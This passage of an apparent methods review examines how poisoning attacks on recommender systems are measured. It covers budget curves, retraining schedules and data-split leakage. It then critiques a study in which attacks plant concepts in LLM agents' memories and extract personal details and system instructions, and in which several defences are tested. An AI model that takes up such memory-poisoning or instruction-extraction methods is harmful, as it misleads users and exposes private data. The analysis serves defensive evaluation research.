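Here ‖∇L(θₛ)‖ is the steepness of the loss at the surrogate, and B limits how quickly the slope can change. A white-box test measures only the first term on the right. Two attacks can do equally well on the surrogate, yet one would be much less effective on a slightly different model because its loss is steep at the surrogate. The paper's technique therefore prepares the fake accounts against an unfavourable model close to the surrogate, so that they depend less on the surrogate's exact parameters.

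The bound requires the two models to be close in the same parameter space, which the paper assumes but does not prove. Models with different architectures may not have matching parameters. Even two matrix factorisation models can give identical scores with embeddings that are far apart, since rotating all user and item embeddings together changes no score.

The technique nevertheless worked in the experiments. One victim was LightGCN, which spreads information along the links between users and items. Its hit ratio at 20 on MovieLens was 4.2% without an attack. RevAdv, an older attack by Tang and colleagues, raised it to 4.9% when prepared on matrix factorisation and to 5.3% when prepared on LightGCN itself. The new technique raised it to 6.4% with accounts prepared on matrix factorisation, so an attacker who did not know the victim did better than one who did but used the older method. A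 white-box result is an upper limit only if the attack makes the best possible use of the attacker's knowledge, which researchers can rarely show.

### A curve instead of one budget

Many comparisons use a single budget, often 1% fake users. In this invented example, two recommenders start with a target hit ratio of zero, and the experimenter repeats the attack with five budgets.

| Fake accounts, as a share of genuine users | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
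|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target hit ratio, system P | 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Target hit ratio, system Q | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% | 30% |

A paper that tests at 1% would report that Q halves the attacker's success, while one that tests at 5% would report that Q triples it. If the results change steadily between the tested budgets, the curves cross at 1.5%. On a platform with a million users, that is 15,000 accounts, and an operator confident of stopping an attacker well before that number should prefer Q. On a forum with 2,000 users, it is 30 accounts, which one person could open, so P may be the better choice.

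Published results contain similar reversals. On the book data, Mao and colleagues' attack with five accounts reached about four people when the victim was matrix factorisation and five when it was Mult-VAE. With ten accounts, it reached twelve and eight respectively. These differences are too small to show which model is safer, but readers would not have seen the reversal if the paper had reported only one of the two budgets.

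Yan and colleagues report a clearer case for a defence in which the server takes the median of the clients' updates instead of their average, to limit the influence of a few extreme ones. At the default budget, this reduced the target group's exposure from 100% to zero on both MovieLens datasets, while most of the other defences they tested let much of the attack through. The median stopped working once the attacker controlled at least 1% of the clients, and on the sparser Steam data it failed even at 0.2%.

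*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* varies the number of fake users from 1% to 9% in steps of two percentage points, with LightGCN as the victim. Attack success grew with the budget on both MovieLens and Gowalla, but more on MovieLens. The paper attributes this to catalogue size, since MovieLens has 3,232 items in this experiment and Gowalla has 14,007. The larger increase on MovieLens also came with fewer fake accounts, as 9% is about 540 accounts there and about 1,180 on Gowalla. The datasets also differ in density and other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of catalogue size.

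The experiment also varied the number of items per fake account, from half the average for genuine users to four times that average. As the number increased, the attack's success rose at first and then fell. The paper suggests that too many items add noise to the fake profiles. A test that used only very long profiles could therefore make a system look more robust than it is.

The decline reflects the attack method more than what the attacker could achieve. The paper defines the budget as a *maximum* number of items, but its method always fills each profile up to that limit. An attacker who may use 152 films per account can stop at 38, so a larger budget cannot make the best available attack weaker. A curve of the attacker's capability should therefore show, for each budget, the best result found with that budget or any smaller one. The raw results should be reported beside it, since they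 show how sensitive the method is to the number of items per profile.

The same reasoning applies to the number of accounts. The experimenter should prepare the attack afresh for each budget, because accounts designed to work as a group of 500 may do badly as a group of 50. The curve should start with a clean run at zero, and repeated runs at each point help separate a real crossing from chance. Labelling the axis with both percentages and numbers of accounts lets readers apply the curve to a platform of another size. When an attack combines two placements, as Hao and colleagues' does, the budget has two dimensions. Plotting one curve for the fake accounts with the original description and another with the rewritten description would show how much each placement contributes.

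The curve also shows the smallest budget that achieves a given exposure. In the invented example, reaching 1% of users takes about 0.23% fake accounts against P and 0.67% against Q. Reaching 10% takes 5% against P but only about 2.1% against Q. An operator who knows what a fake account costs on a particular platform can convert these budgets into money and compare them with what the extra exposure would be worth to a seller.

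## When the attack happens and how long its effect lasts

Each point on a budget curve usually comes from a single measurement. On a live platform, fake accounts arrive on particular days, the model retrains on its own schedule, and genuine users keep adding data, so the same attack with the same budget can look strong one week and weak another.

### One injection, one retraining, one measurement

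Most poisoning experiments follow a static protocol. The experimenter adds all the fake data to a fixed dataset, trains the recommender from scratch on the mixture, and measures the result once. *SemanticShield* (2025) defines an attack this way, and the definition in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) has no time variable either.

This protocol leaves out the retraining schedule. *Curie* (2016), a paper on defending classifiers, describes two ways to keep a model current. With periodic retraining, the system stores new data and trains a new model after a fixed interval or when performance drops too far. With incremental updating, it adjusts the existing model whenever new data arrives. If a platform retrains weekly, fake accounts opened the day after a retraining cannot affect the model for six days. If the platform deletes them in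 that time, the attack has no effect, but the static protocol would still record a full success.

Attackers may not know when a recommender will be retrained. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) assume that theirs does not in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, and they note that retraining an online recommender can take from hours to days. However, they measured their attack only once. Using data on Amazon's beauty products, they held back each user's last two purchases, trained on the earlier ones and tried to get target items into the predictions for the final purchase. Against a model that takes the order of purchases into account, with 3% fake accounts, the target items reached the top ten for 5.5% of the 20 targeted users, or about one person. The experiment preserves the order of events within each user's history but not across users.

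### Splits that let the model learn from the future

The order across users depends on how the experimenter divides the data into a training set and a test set.

| Split | Test set | Can the model train on the same user's later actions? | On other users' later actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share of all interactions | Yes | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | Each user's last interaction | No | Yes |
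| Per-user temporal | The last part of each user's history, such as 20% | No | Yes |
| Global temporal | Everything after one date | No | No |

Only the global temporal split limits the model to data that a platform would have had at the time. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains why leave-one-out leaks later data even though it keeps each user's own ratings in chronological order. Suppose Emma last rated a film in 2015. Farid shared her taste until then and rated new films in 2018. Collaborative filtering links Emma to Farid, so the model may recommend a film from 2018 when it is supposed to predict Emma's choice in 2015.

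Ji and colleagues tested how data from later years affects recommendations, using four recommenders and four datasets that each cover ten years. They predicted the last interactions of users who left in the fifth year, first without the later years and then adding them one at a time. With all ten years, 12% of the items that SASRec, a sequential recommender, suggested on Amazon's music data did not yet exist at the time of the interaction it was predicting. A matrix factorisation model on MovieLens made only four such recommendations out of 63,420.

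With the later data, accuracy changed by between −38.1% and +89.5%, depending on the dataset, model and measure. Both extremes came from the same neural recommender on two Amazon datasets. Later data can reveal more about users' tastes, but it can also lead a recommender to suggest items that do not exist yet, which can never be correct predictions.

Leakage can also inflate or understate an attack's measured success. If the attacker's surrogate trains on the complete dataset, the attacker knows which items will become popular and who will like them. No real attacker knows this, so the measured success tends to be inflated. Zhang, Li and colleagues' attacker has this knowledge because it can read every user's full history. In the victim model, however, future items can take places in the top K and keep the target out, which understates the attack's success. Ji and colleagues measured accuracy,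 not attacks, so their percentages do not show the size of either effect.

The way the data is split for testing also affects which users count. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) compared splits on eight datasets, including the Amazon beauty data, which spans about 12 years. Leave-one-out tests on each user's final purchase, and in the beauty data those purchases were spread over about ten years. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore treated people who shopped a decade apart as if an attack could reach them all at once. When Gusak and colleagues instead reserved the most recent 10% of interactions for testing, only 10% to 44% of users, depending on the dataset, were still active in that period. A hit ratio calculated over all genuine users may therefore mostly count people who had left before the attack.

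Global splits have nevertheless been rare. In *Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models*, Meng, McCreadie and colleagues (2020) found that researchers had tested only 2 of 17 models with one. Gusak and colleagues found that 77.3% of 75 papers on sequential recommenders from 2022 to 2024 used leave-one-out. Said and Bellogín (2026) report in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* that even reproducibility studies mostly use the same limited set of evaluation protocols.

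The choice of data split can change which recommender looks best. On one of Meng and colleagues' two grocery datasets, of seven models, the one with the highest NDCG under leave-one-out came third under a global split. They also filtered the data differently for the two splits, which cut the number of users from 9,238 to 1,997, so the split may not be the only cause of the change in ranking.

Gusak and colleagues tested over 200 model configurations, using the same filtered data throughout. Their reference was a global split in which the model predicts every later interaction in turn, which they consider closest to real use. They compared how each split ordered the configurations using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For NDCG at 10, leave-one-out had an average correlation of 0.71 with the reference, so it reversed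 about one pair in seven. A global split in which the model predicts only each user's last interaction reached 0.83, or about one reversed pair in twelve. A comparison of defences could be just as sensitive to the split, but these experiments did not test defences.

### Measuring a curve instead of a point

To follow an attack over time, the experimenter can run two copies of the recommender on the same stream of genuine data. Both retrain on the same dates, but only one receives the fake data. The attack's gain in round t is the target's hit ratio in the attacked copy minus its hit ratio in the clean one. The clean copy has to be measured in every round, not just before the attack, because recommendations also change without an attack. When Gusak and colleagues retrained a recommender on the beauty data to include the most recent training period, its NDCG rose from 0.022 to 0.040.

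In this invented example, a site has 10,000 active users in each of ten retraining rounds. Attack A inserts all its fake data before round 1, while attack B inserts a fifth of its data before each of the first five rounds. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 20 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
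| Attack B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Five measures summarise the curves. An effect counts here if the gain is at least one percentage point. The platform detects A after round 2 and B after round 6.

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to first effect | Retrainings until the gain reaches the threshold | 1 | 2 |
| Peak | Highest gain in any round | 20 points | 9 points |
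| Persistence | Rounds after the last injection in which the gain stays at or above the threshold | 6 | At least 6 |
| Cumulative exposure | Sum over all rounds of gain × active users | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Exposure before detection | The same sum up to the round of detection | 3,300 | 2,700 |

A has the higher peak, but B has more total exposure. A single measurement would favour A if taken after round 3 and B if taken after round 4. The length of the experiment also matters, because A leads in total exposure by 4,900 to 1,800 after five rounds and B overtakes it only in round 9. The table gives only a lower bound on B's persistence because the experiment ends while the gain is still seven points.

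Taking detection into account reverses the order again, because A reaches more users before the platform detects it than B does, even though B stays hidden for four more rounds. If the platform deletes the fake data immediately but keeps using the old model for one more round, the totals rise to 4,100 for A and 3,600 for B. A report should therefore give both the date of detection and the date a cleaned model goes into service. Cumulative exposure counts a person again in each round they see the target, so it is also useful to report how many different people saw it.

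"Persistence" also needs a qualifier. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) separates poisoned behaviour that survives a defence from behaviour that survives further training. The corresponding tests for a recommender are to delete the fake accounts and check whether the target remains visible, or to leave them in the data and check again later. For agent-based systems, Hu and colleagues' success rates per round also show how quickly success changes in the early rounds and where it levels off.

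The timing of the injection itself can be part of the attacker's budget. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, define two quantities for this:

earliness = end of data collection − date of the earliest poisoned record + 1

duration = date of the latest poisoned record − date of the earliest + 1

For the model trained in round 10, attacks A and B in the example both have an earliness of 10 rounds, but A has a duration of 1 round and B has a duration of 5. Limiting earliness and duration makes sense when an attacker can easily create any number of fake records but cannot backdate them. Wang and Feizi's benchmark tests classification of news headlines rather than recommendation. It covers 71 months, and the model that classifies each month's headlines trains only on earlier months. A recommender experiment could use the same schedule.

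### Attacks followed across updates

In *Temporal Defences for Robust Recommendations*, Lathia, Hailes and Capra (2011) followed attacks on a recommender through a series of updates. They took five samples of 10,000 Netflix users and updated a neighbour-based recommender every week. In week 125, they added 100 fake users, each of whom gave random ratings to about 10,000 films. Netflix users who rated anything in a given week rated about 5 to 15 films on average.

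The prediction error rose and stayed higher for the rest of the updates. Part of this persistence may come from how Lathia and colleagues measured the error. They averaged it over all predictions made up to each date, so a bad week keeps the average higher even if later predictions are as good as before. Measuring the error for each week separately would show whether the damage lasted.

Ignoring new users' ratings until they returned in a later week removed the effect of this attack, because the fake users never returned. An attacker can get around this rule by spreading the ratings out, so Lathia and colleagues also distributed the same number of fake ratings over 10, 20, 50 or 100 weeks. The longer the attack took, the less it raised the error, probably because more genuine ratings arrived in the meantime. The fake users had no target item, so the experiment does not show whether a slow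 push attack also gains less exposure.

Whether new genuine data dilutes a push attack depends on who supplies it. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, studied attacks on groups of users with similar tastes. When the system updates an item's list of numbers v and keeps the users' lists u fixed, it calculates

v = (Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ × Σ uᵢrᵢ

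Here rᵢ is user i's rating, λ keeps the numbers small, I is the identity matrix, and both sums include only users who rated the item. In the simplest case, each user's list is the single number 1 and λ is zero, so v is the item's average rating. Five genuine ratings of 2 stars and five fake ratings of 5 stars average 3.5. The average stays at 3.5 if a thousand new users join but never rate the item, and falls to 2.5 if the item receives twenty more genuine ratings of 2 stars.

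With longer lists, the raters' tastes matter too. Shams and Leith prove that enough genuine ratings from the targeted group will protect the item's numbers from the attack, while ratings from other groups may not. A platform could therefore gain many users without weakening an attack on a niche film.

The result changes if the system updates the users' lists and keeps the items' lists fixed. The fake accounts then leave genuine users' lists unchanged and shift only the group's average, so more genuine users in that group do dilute the attack. Shams and Leith found the attack much stronger when the items' lists were updated, so on a platform that refreshes users daily and items weekly, most of the effect might appear only after the weekly update. However, they compared separate attacks under different conditions and did not follow one attack over time.

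An attack's effect can also fade when a model is trained incrementally. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found that, for classifiers, changing one stretch of a data stream mostly affects the models trained soon afterwards. It therefore proposes an attack that changes some early examples and then reinforces the effect with more changes later in the stream. There is little comparable evidence for recommenders. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists attacks on incrementally updated models, such as those used for personalised recommendation, as a subject for future research.

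### Clean-up and feedback from users

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited paid reviewers on Facebook. The products' average ratings rose and then fell back within two to four weeks, but their sales rank and search position were still better more than four weeks later. An evaluation based on ratings alone would have missed this longer-lasting effect.

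Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average to do so. If a recommender were retrained weekly on all posted reviews, a review that stayed up for 100 days would have been in the training data for about 14 successive models. The study by He and colleagues covered reviews, search and sales, and did not isolate the effect on recommendations.

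Clean-up may also come too late to remove the attack's indirect effects. Suppose 20 fake accounts get a product shown to 2,000 people, and 3% of those people click on it. The next training set then contains 60 genuine clicks that the attack caused, and they remain after the platform deletes the fake accounts. A recommender that learns from clicks may treat them as a sign of interest and show the product to more people, some of whom may click too.

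This feedback can also work against the attacker if the system records dissatisfaction. He and colleagues found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews increased and sales fell significantly. The campaigns did not produce self-sustaining growth, even for new products with few reviews. A recommender that records only purchases would count disappointed buyers' purchases as evidence in the product's favour.

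Researchers cannot measure how strong the feedback is from a fixed dataset, because the dataset contains users' reactions to the items they saw, not to those an attack would have shown them. An offline experiment therefore has to simulate the missing clicks, and the assumed click rate can determine whether the target's exposure grows or fades. Running the simulation with several click rates, including zero, shows how much of the cumulative exposure comes from the fake data and how much from the assumption about users.

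## An experiment that varied the conditions together

The experiments described so far come from different papers, so a difference between two results can have many causes. Hu and colleagues tested six attacks and four defences on one agent-based recommender, varying the number of items each user agent handles per turn and the number of users per item. For one attack, they also varied the attacker's share of the agents, the side on which the attack enters and the language model.

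RecSys' *Accepted Contributions* (2026), the list of papers at a leading conference on recommender systems, puts the work in the reproducibility track. The attacks and defences come from earlier research, mostly on agent systems that do not make recommendations.

### Five versions of one system

The recommender is a version of AgentCF, the system of user and item agents, with 100 users from the MovieLens-100K dataset. At each turn, every user agent judges k films: it likes or dislikes a single film, chooses between two, or ranks three. The user agent then updates its memory, and the film agents update their descriptions.

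The second condition is the number of users per item, ρ. The system always has 100 users, but the catalogue has 200, 100 or 50 films, so ρ is 0.5, 1 or 2.

The published curves cover only five of the possible combinations of k and ρ. They vary k with 100 films and vary ρ with k fixed at 2. Since each of the 100 user agents handles k films, a film agent has an average of ρk contacts with users per turn.

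| Version | Films | Contacts per user agent | Contacts per film agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, ρ = 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 2, ρ = 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| k = 3, ρ = 1 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| k = 2, ρ = 0.5 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| k = 2, ρ = 2 | 50 | 2 | 4 |

Raising k gives both kinds of agent more contacts, while raising ρ gives more contacts only to the film agents. The five versions cannot show whether k matters more in a small catalogue than in a large one, because only the versions with 100 films set k to 1 or 3.

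Each change alters more than one condition. Liking one film and ranking three are different tasks with different prompts, so a difference between k = 1 and k = 3 may come from the task rather than the extra contacts. Drawing a new catalogue also changes how the interactions are spread over the films. Hu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Their system also differs from the original AgentCF, in which Zhang and colleagues left the rejected item's memory unchanged because the language model tended to exaggerate that item's faults. Hu and colleagues' version updates the descriptions of both films, so a contaminated user agent can pass planted text to two films per turn instead of one. The value of k might therefore matter less in the original. Hu and colleagues also call MovieLens-100K AgentCF's standard benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues tested the original on Amazon data for CDs and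 office products.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how far a preference spreads from agent to agent, which is the same route the attacks use. They gave one user agent an unusual preference and let the system run. More and more user agents with similar behaviour expressed the preference, although the proportion fell as it spread to a wider group.

### What the experiment counts

In the main experiments, the attacker controls a quarter of the agents of each kind. In attacks that spread content, the attacker typically plants a concept that honest agents would be unlikely to mention, such as Letterist cinema, a French avant-garde movement. The contamination rate is the share of honest agents that carry the concept. In attacks that steal information, the leakage rate is the share of secret material, such as personal details or the system's own instructions, that the attacker recovers.

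A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges contamination by comparing each memory with the agent's original memory and the planted concept. Hu and colleagues spot-checked its verdicts with automatic searches for the same or similar text, but did not calibrate it against human judgements. In one version with one of the defences running, the judge flagged only 3.3% of honest user agents, so it probably raised few false alarms about users there. The number of contaminated memories it missed and its accuracy on film descriptions are unknown.

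The paper reports contamination rates for user and film agents separately. When k rose from 1 to 2, the share of honest agents that TOMA, one of the attacks, contaminated rose from 50.0% to 64.5% for user agents and from 27.6% to 73.7% for film agents. The film agents went from the less affected group to the more affected one, which a combined rate would not have shown.

Each curve typically rises quickly and then levels off, so Hu and colleagues also separate the early slope from the plateau, the average rate after the curve levels off. The paper gives no rule for where the early phase ends, so another team could calculate a different slope from the same curve.

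### An "F1" that is not F1

Two of the attacks also try to work out which users have interacted with which films. Hu and colleagues score the result with a measure they call "Topology Similarity F1", but their formula is the Jaccard similarity. If the attacker guesses G links, T links really exist and C of the guesses are correct, then

Jaccard = C / (G + T − C)

F1 = 2C / (G + T) = 2 × Jaccard / (1 + Jaccard)

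A second measure, "Edge FPR", has a similar problem. FPR usually stands for false positive rate, the share of non-existent links that the attacker wrongly guesses. Hu and colleagues instead divide the wrong guesses by all guesses, which gives 1 minus the precision.

In this invented example, 100 users and 100 films form 10,000 possible pairs, of which 400 are real links.

| | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
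|---|---|---|
| Links guessed | 200 | 500 |
| Correct guesses | 120 | 160 |
| Share of real links found (recall) | 30% | 40% |
| Share of guesses that are correct (precision) | 60% | 32% |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| "Edge FPR" as the paper defines it | 40% | 68% |
| Usual false positive rate | 0.8% | 3.5% |

F1 is higher than the Jaccard similarity unless both are 0 or 1, but the two always rank any two results in the same order. The wrong label therefore does not affect comparisons between single results within the paper. It matters for comparisons with F1 scores from elsewhere, since a score of 0.30 here corresponds to an F1 of 0.46. The error rates are even less comparable, as 40% by one definition is 0.8% by the other.

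### Where more contact helps an attack spread

Four of the attacks spread content. CORBA plants text that copies itself and blocks the agents that take it up. NetSafe spreads misinformation. TOMA plants content in films that connect many users, and MASTER gives the attacker's user agents selfish personas. The table summarises how the results changed as k or ρ rose. "Up" means contamination also rose, "none" means there was no meaningful difference, and "mixed" means the results followed no consistent order. The first word in each cell is for user agents and the second is for film agents.

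| Attack | Higher k, early slope | Higher k, plateau | Higher ρ, early slope | Higher ρ, plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORBA | up / up | up / up | mixed / up | mixed / mixed |
| NetSafe | mixed / mixed | mixed / up | mixed / up | mixed / up |
| TOMA | up / up | up / up | mixed / mixed | none / up |
| MASTER | up / up | mixed / mixed | mixed / mixed | mixed / mixed |

A higher k helped the attacker in 11 of 16 comparisons, while a higher ρ helped in only four, all involving film agents. This is consistent with the number of contacts each agent has, because a smaller catalogue brings film agents more visitors but leaves each user agent with the same number of films per turn.

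Extra contacts also seem to bring diminishing returns. With CORBA, the curves for k = 2 and k = 3 ended close together, both above the curve for k = 1. In earlier experiments on other agent systems, CORBA had contaminated nearly all agents within 20 turns. Hu and colleagues expected lower rates in AgentCF because its agents rewrite their memories after each choice and can lose some of the planted text.

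NetSafe is the clearest case of a version with slower growth reaching a higher plateau. Contamination of film agents grew fastest at k = 3, then k = 1, then k = 2, but the final level rose steadily with k, so k = 2 overtook k = 1. For MASTER, the differences between versions shrank over time. According to the paper's text, MASTER's plateaus were generally higher at higher k, but the summary table shows no consistent order.

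According to the rates printed beside the curves, NetSafe contaminated 56.6%, 62.5% and 75.0% of honest film agents as k rose from 1 to 3, and 48.0%, 62.5% and 76.9% as ρ rose from 0.5 to 2. For user agents, the rates at the three values of k were 31.6%, 32.2% and 30.3%.

These percentages fit a count of 76 honest user agents, so the three user rates correspond to about 24, 24.5 and 23 agents (the half suggests an average of two readings or runs). Hu and colleagues call the effect of k on user agents non-monotonic, but a difference of one or two agents is weak evidence of any pattern. If the agents were independent, chance would typically move such a rate by about five percentage points. Because the agents contaminate each other, a repeated run could differ by more. The paper has no statistics from repeated runs, so the 14-agent rise among film agents between k = 1 and k = 3 is much more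 credible than the small differences among user agents.

### Stealing details and mapping the network

The attacks that only steal information depended on k and hardly at all on ρ. For MAMA, Hu and colleagues planted 13 personal details, such as contact data and locations, in user agents' memories, and the attacker tried to obtain them in conversation. Leakage rose faster at first when k was higher, but it ended at nearly the same level for k = 2 and k = 3, well above the level for k = 1.

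MASLeak targets the system's instructions and structure. It also started faster with each increase in k, but final leakage was highest at k = 2. Hu and colleagues suggest that more contacts add little once the attack has reached enough agents. That would explain why leakage did not rise further at k = 3, but not why it was lower than at k = 2. The drop may be due to the change of task or to chance.

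The results were different for reconstructing who interacted with which film. TOMA and MASTER both did better in smaller catalogues, and k made little difference to MASTER. TOMA improved fastest at k = 3, but its final score was best at k = 2. At k = 3 it found more of the real links but also made more wrong guesses, like the bold attacker in the example.

Part of the advantage in small catalogues may come from the measure. With 100 users, there are 20,000 possible user-film pairs when the catalogue has 200 films and 5,000 when it has 50. If the number of real links stays the same, a random guess is four times as likely to be right in the smaller catalogue. Scoring random guesses in each version would show how much of the improvement is due to the attacker.

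### The attacker's share, entry point and language model

Hu and colleagues used NetSafe to test the effect of raising the attacker's share of agents from 10% to 25%, 50% and 75%. With larger shares, contamination grew faster and levelled off sooner. The increase affected user agents more than film agents.

The rates for user agents also fluctuated more, which the paper attributes to recovery through contact with honest agents. At the highest share, only about 25 honest user agents remain, so a single agent changes the rate by four percentage points. Some of the fluctuation in those runs may be due to the small number of agents.

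How the planted concept spread also depended on whether the attack started with films or users. In an adapted version of the attack by Yang, Yu and colleagues, the concept starts in film descriptions, where user agents read it directly and then pass it to other films. In an adapted version of Ning and colleagues' attack, the concept starts in user agents' memories. It reached films easily but spread poorly among users, since it had to pass through a film to reach another user.

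An attack that altered words in film descriptions spread much less than one that planted a new concept, though both started from the film side. After each interaction, the language model rewrites the memory as a fluent summary, which repairs odd wording but keeps the meaning. Testing only the altered-wording attack would have made the system look much safer.

All of these results come from one set of films, and another experiment suggests that the stronger entry side can depend on the catalogue. On the CD data, restoring the original description weakened the attack by Hao and colleagues more than making its fake users behave randomly. On film and television data, random behaviour weakened the attack more, with the target reaching 8.0% of users, compared with 17.0% when the original description was restored. These figures measure recommendations rather than contaminated memories, so they don't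 contradict Hu and colleagues' result, but they are a reason not to generalise it.

The main experiments used the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B. Hu and colleagues repeated NetSafe with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 4 Maverick. Systems built on newer models were harder to contaminate, especially those using the two Claude models. Hu and colleagues suggest that better safety training and wider knowledge help these models correct planted misinformation when they rewrite a memory, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged memories it had written itself. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

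### Four defences

Two of the defences try to identify compromised agents. G-Safeguard trains a neural network on labelled examples of attackers and cuts the outgoing links of agents it flags. BlindGuard learns only from normal interactions and looks for agents that deviate from them. The other two were designed against particular attacks. T-Guard, designed against TOMA, tracks how suspicion spreads through the network and restricts or blocks memory updates. M-Guard, designed against MASTER, watches for leaked instructions, monitors important agents more often and adds warnings to every agent's instructions in advance.

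The table shows contamination without and with the defence, in percent of honest agents.

| Version | NetSafe and G-Safeguard, users | NetSafe and G-Safeguard, films | TOMA and T-Guard, users | TOMA and T-Guard, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, ρ = 1 | 31.6 → 3.3 | 56.6 → 59.9 | 50.0 → 35.5 | 27.6 → 13.2 |
| k = 2, ρ = 1 | 32.2 → 5.9 | 62.5 → 47.4 | 64.5 → 50.0 | 73.7 → 52.6 |
| k = 3, ρ = 1 | 30.3 → 5.3 | 75.0 → 50.0 | 68.4 → 32.9 | 81.6 → 50.0 |
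| k = 2, ρ = 0.5 | 22.4 → 3.9 | 48.0 → 42.7 | 65.8 → 28.9 | 70.7 → 19.3 |
| k = 2, ρ = 2 | 30.3 → 11.2 | 76.9 → 56.4 | 59.2 → 32.9 | 87.2 → 76.9 |

G-Safeguard protected user agents in every version but left about half of the film agents contaminated. Reporting only the results for user agents could make it look like a near-complete success. G-Safeguard protected film agents least in the two versions where each had only one contact per turn.

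A defence can remove more contamination even as the system becomes less safe. As ρ rose from 0.5 to 2, G-Safeguard's reduction for film agents grew from 5.3 to 20.5 percentage points, partly because there was more contamination to remove, but the remaining contamination also rose, from 42.7% to 56.4%. Even with the defence, the 50-film catalogue was more contaminated than the undefended 200-film catalogue.

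By contrast, T-Guard's reduction for film agents fell from 51.4 points to 21.1 and then 10.3 as ρ rose. The paper's summary lists this case as having no consistent order. Its table has symbols for an increase, no difference and no clear order, but none for a decrease, so some of its "mixed" results may be steady declines.

BlindGuard moderately reduced contamination among user agents in most versions but had little effect on film agents, except in the smallest catalogue. Hu and colleagues suggest that it works less well on film agents because some have many more contacts than others, whereas every user agent has the same number. M-Guard generally worked better in smaller catalogues, and its effect on the plateau did not depend consistently on k. None of the tests used an attacker who redesigned the attack to get past the defence.

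Hu and colleagues also did not measure whether the defended system still recommends well. A defence that blocked every memory update could stop contamination completely, but the agents would no longer learn. Zhang and colleagues' tests of AgentCF give an idea of how this might affect accuracy. When they replaced the user agents' memories with plain lists of past purchases, the share of tests in which the item the user had really chosen ranked first among ten candidates fell from 20.7% to 11.0% on CD data. On office products, it rose slightly, from 20.7% to 22.0%. Restricting memory could therefore reduce accuracy greatly or hardly at all, and contamination rates do not measure this effect.

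The same gap affects the attacks, since contaminating a memory doesn't necessarily change any recommendation. Hao and colleagues report both the target's exposure and ordinary recommendation quality. On the CD data, the ordinary hit ratio at 10 was 11% under one of their two weakened attacks and 10% under the other, compared with 13% without an attack. The hit ratio at 20 hardly changed.

### Predicting the plateau with a formula

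Running hundreds of language-model agents is expensive, so Hu and colleagues looked for a formula that could rank versions of the system by risk in advance. They borrowed a model from epidemiology in which an agent that recovers can be infected again.

Let x be the share of contaminated user agents and y the share of contaminated film agents. (The paper writes both as ρ with a subscript, although ρ also stands for users per item.) A user agent that handles k films meets at least one contaminated film with probability 1 − (1 − y)^k. The model is

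change in x per turn ≈ β(1 − x)[1 − (1 − y)^k] − x[(1 − y)kγ + r]

The first part describes clean agents that become contaminated, and β is their susceptibility. The second part describes recovery. Each contact with a clean film contributes γ to recovery, and r is the recovery that does not depend on contacts.

At the plateau, the two parts are equal. Hu and colleagues then set y to α, the share of film agents that the attacker controls from the start, and absorb β into γ and r. This gives

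R_U = [1 − (1 − α)^k] / [(1 − α)kγ + r]

R_U is the odds x / (1 − x), so a value of 1 means half of the user agents are contaminated. When α is 0.25, two choices of γ and r give opposite results.

| k | Chance of meeting a compromised film | R_U with γ = 0.1 and r = 0.3 | R_U with γ = 0.5 and r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 58% | 1.10 | 0.47 |

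As k goes from 1 to 3, predicted contamination rises from 40% to 52% of user agents in the first case and falls from 34% to 32% in the second. Each additional film adds less to the chance of encountering a compromised film, because the agent may already have encountered one, but it adds the same amount to recovery. More contact therefore increases contamination when recovery per contact is weak and reduces it when recovery is strong.

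The formula alone does not determine which case applies. Hu and colleagues chose γ and r for each attack and each kind of agent so that the predicted order matched the observed order as closely as possible. With γ at 0.3 and r at 0.1, the highest value is at k = 2, so depending on the parameters, the formula can produce four of the six possible orders of three versions, all except the two that put k = 2 last. A good match after such fitting is weak evidence that the formula can predict anything. A fairer test would be to fit γ and r on some versions and use them to predict the others.

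Even with fitting, the formula matched better for some attack goals, kinds of agent and phases of the attack than for others, and Hu and colleagues call it an oversimplification. The abstract on the RecSys page still presents prediction as the third main contribution, but the final paper describes it as exploratory.

One weakness is that the formula ignores films contaminated after the start. It assumes that 25% of film agents carry the planted content, but NetSafe later contaminated 62.5% of the honest agents when k was 2 and ρ was 1.

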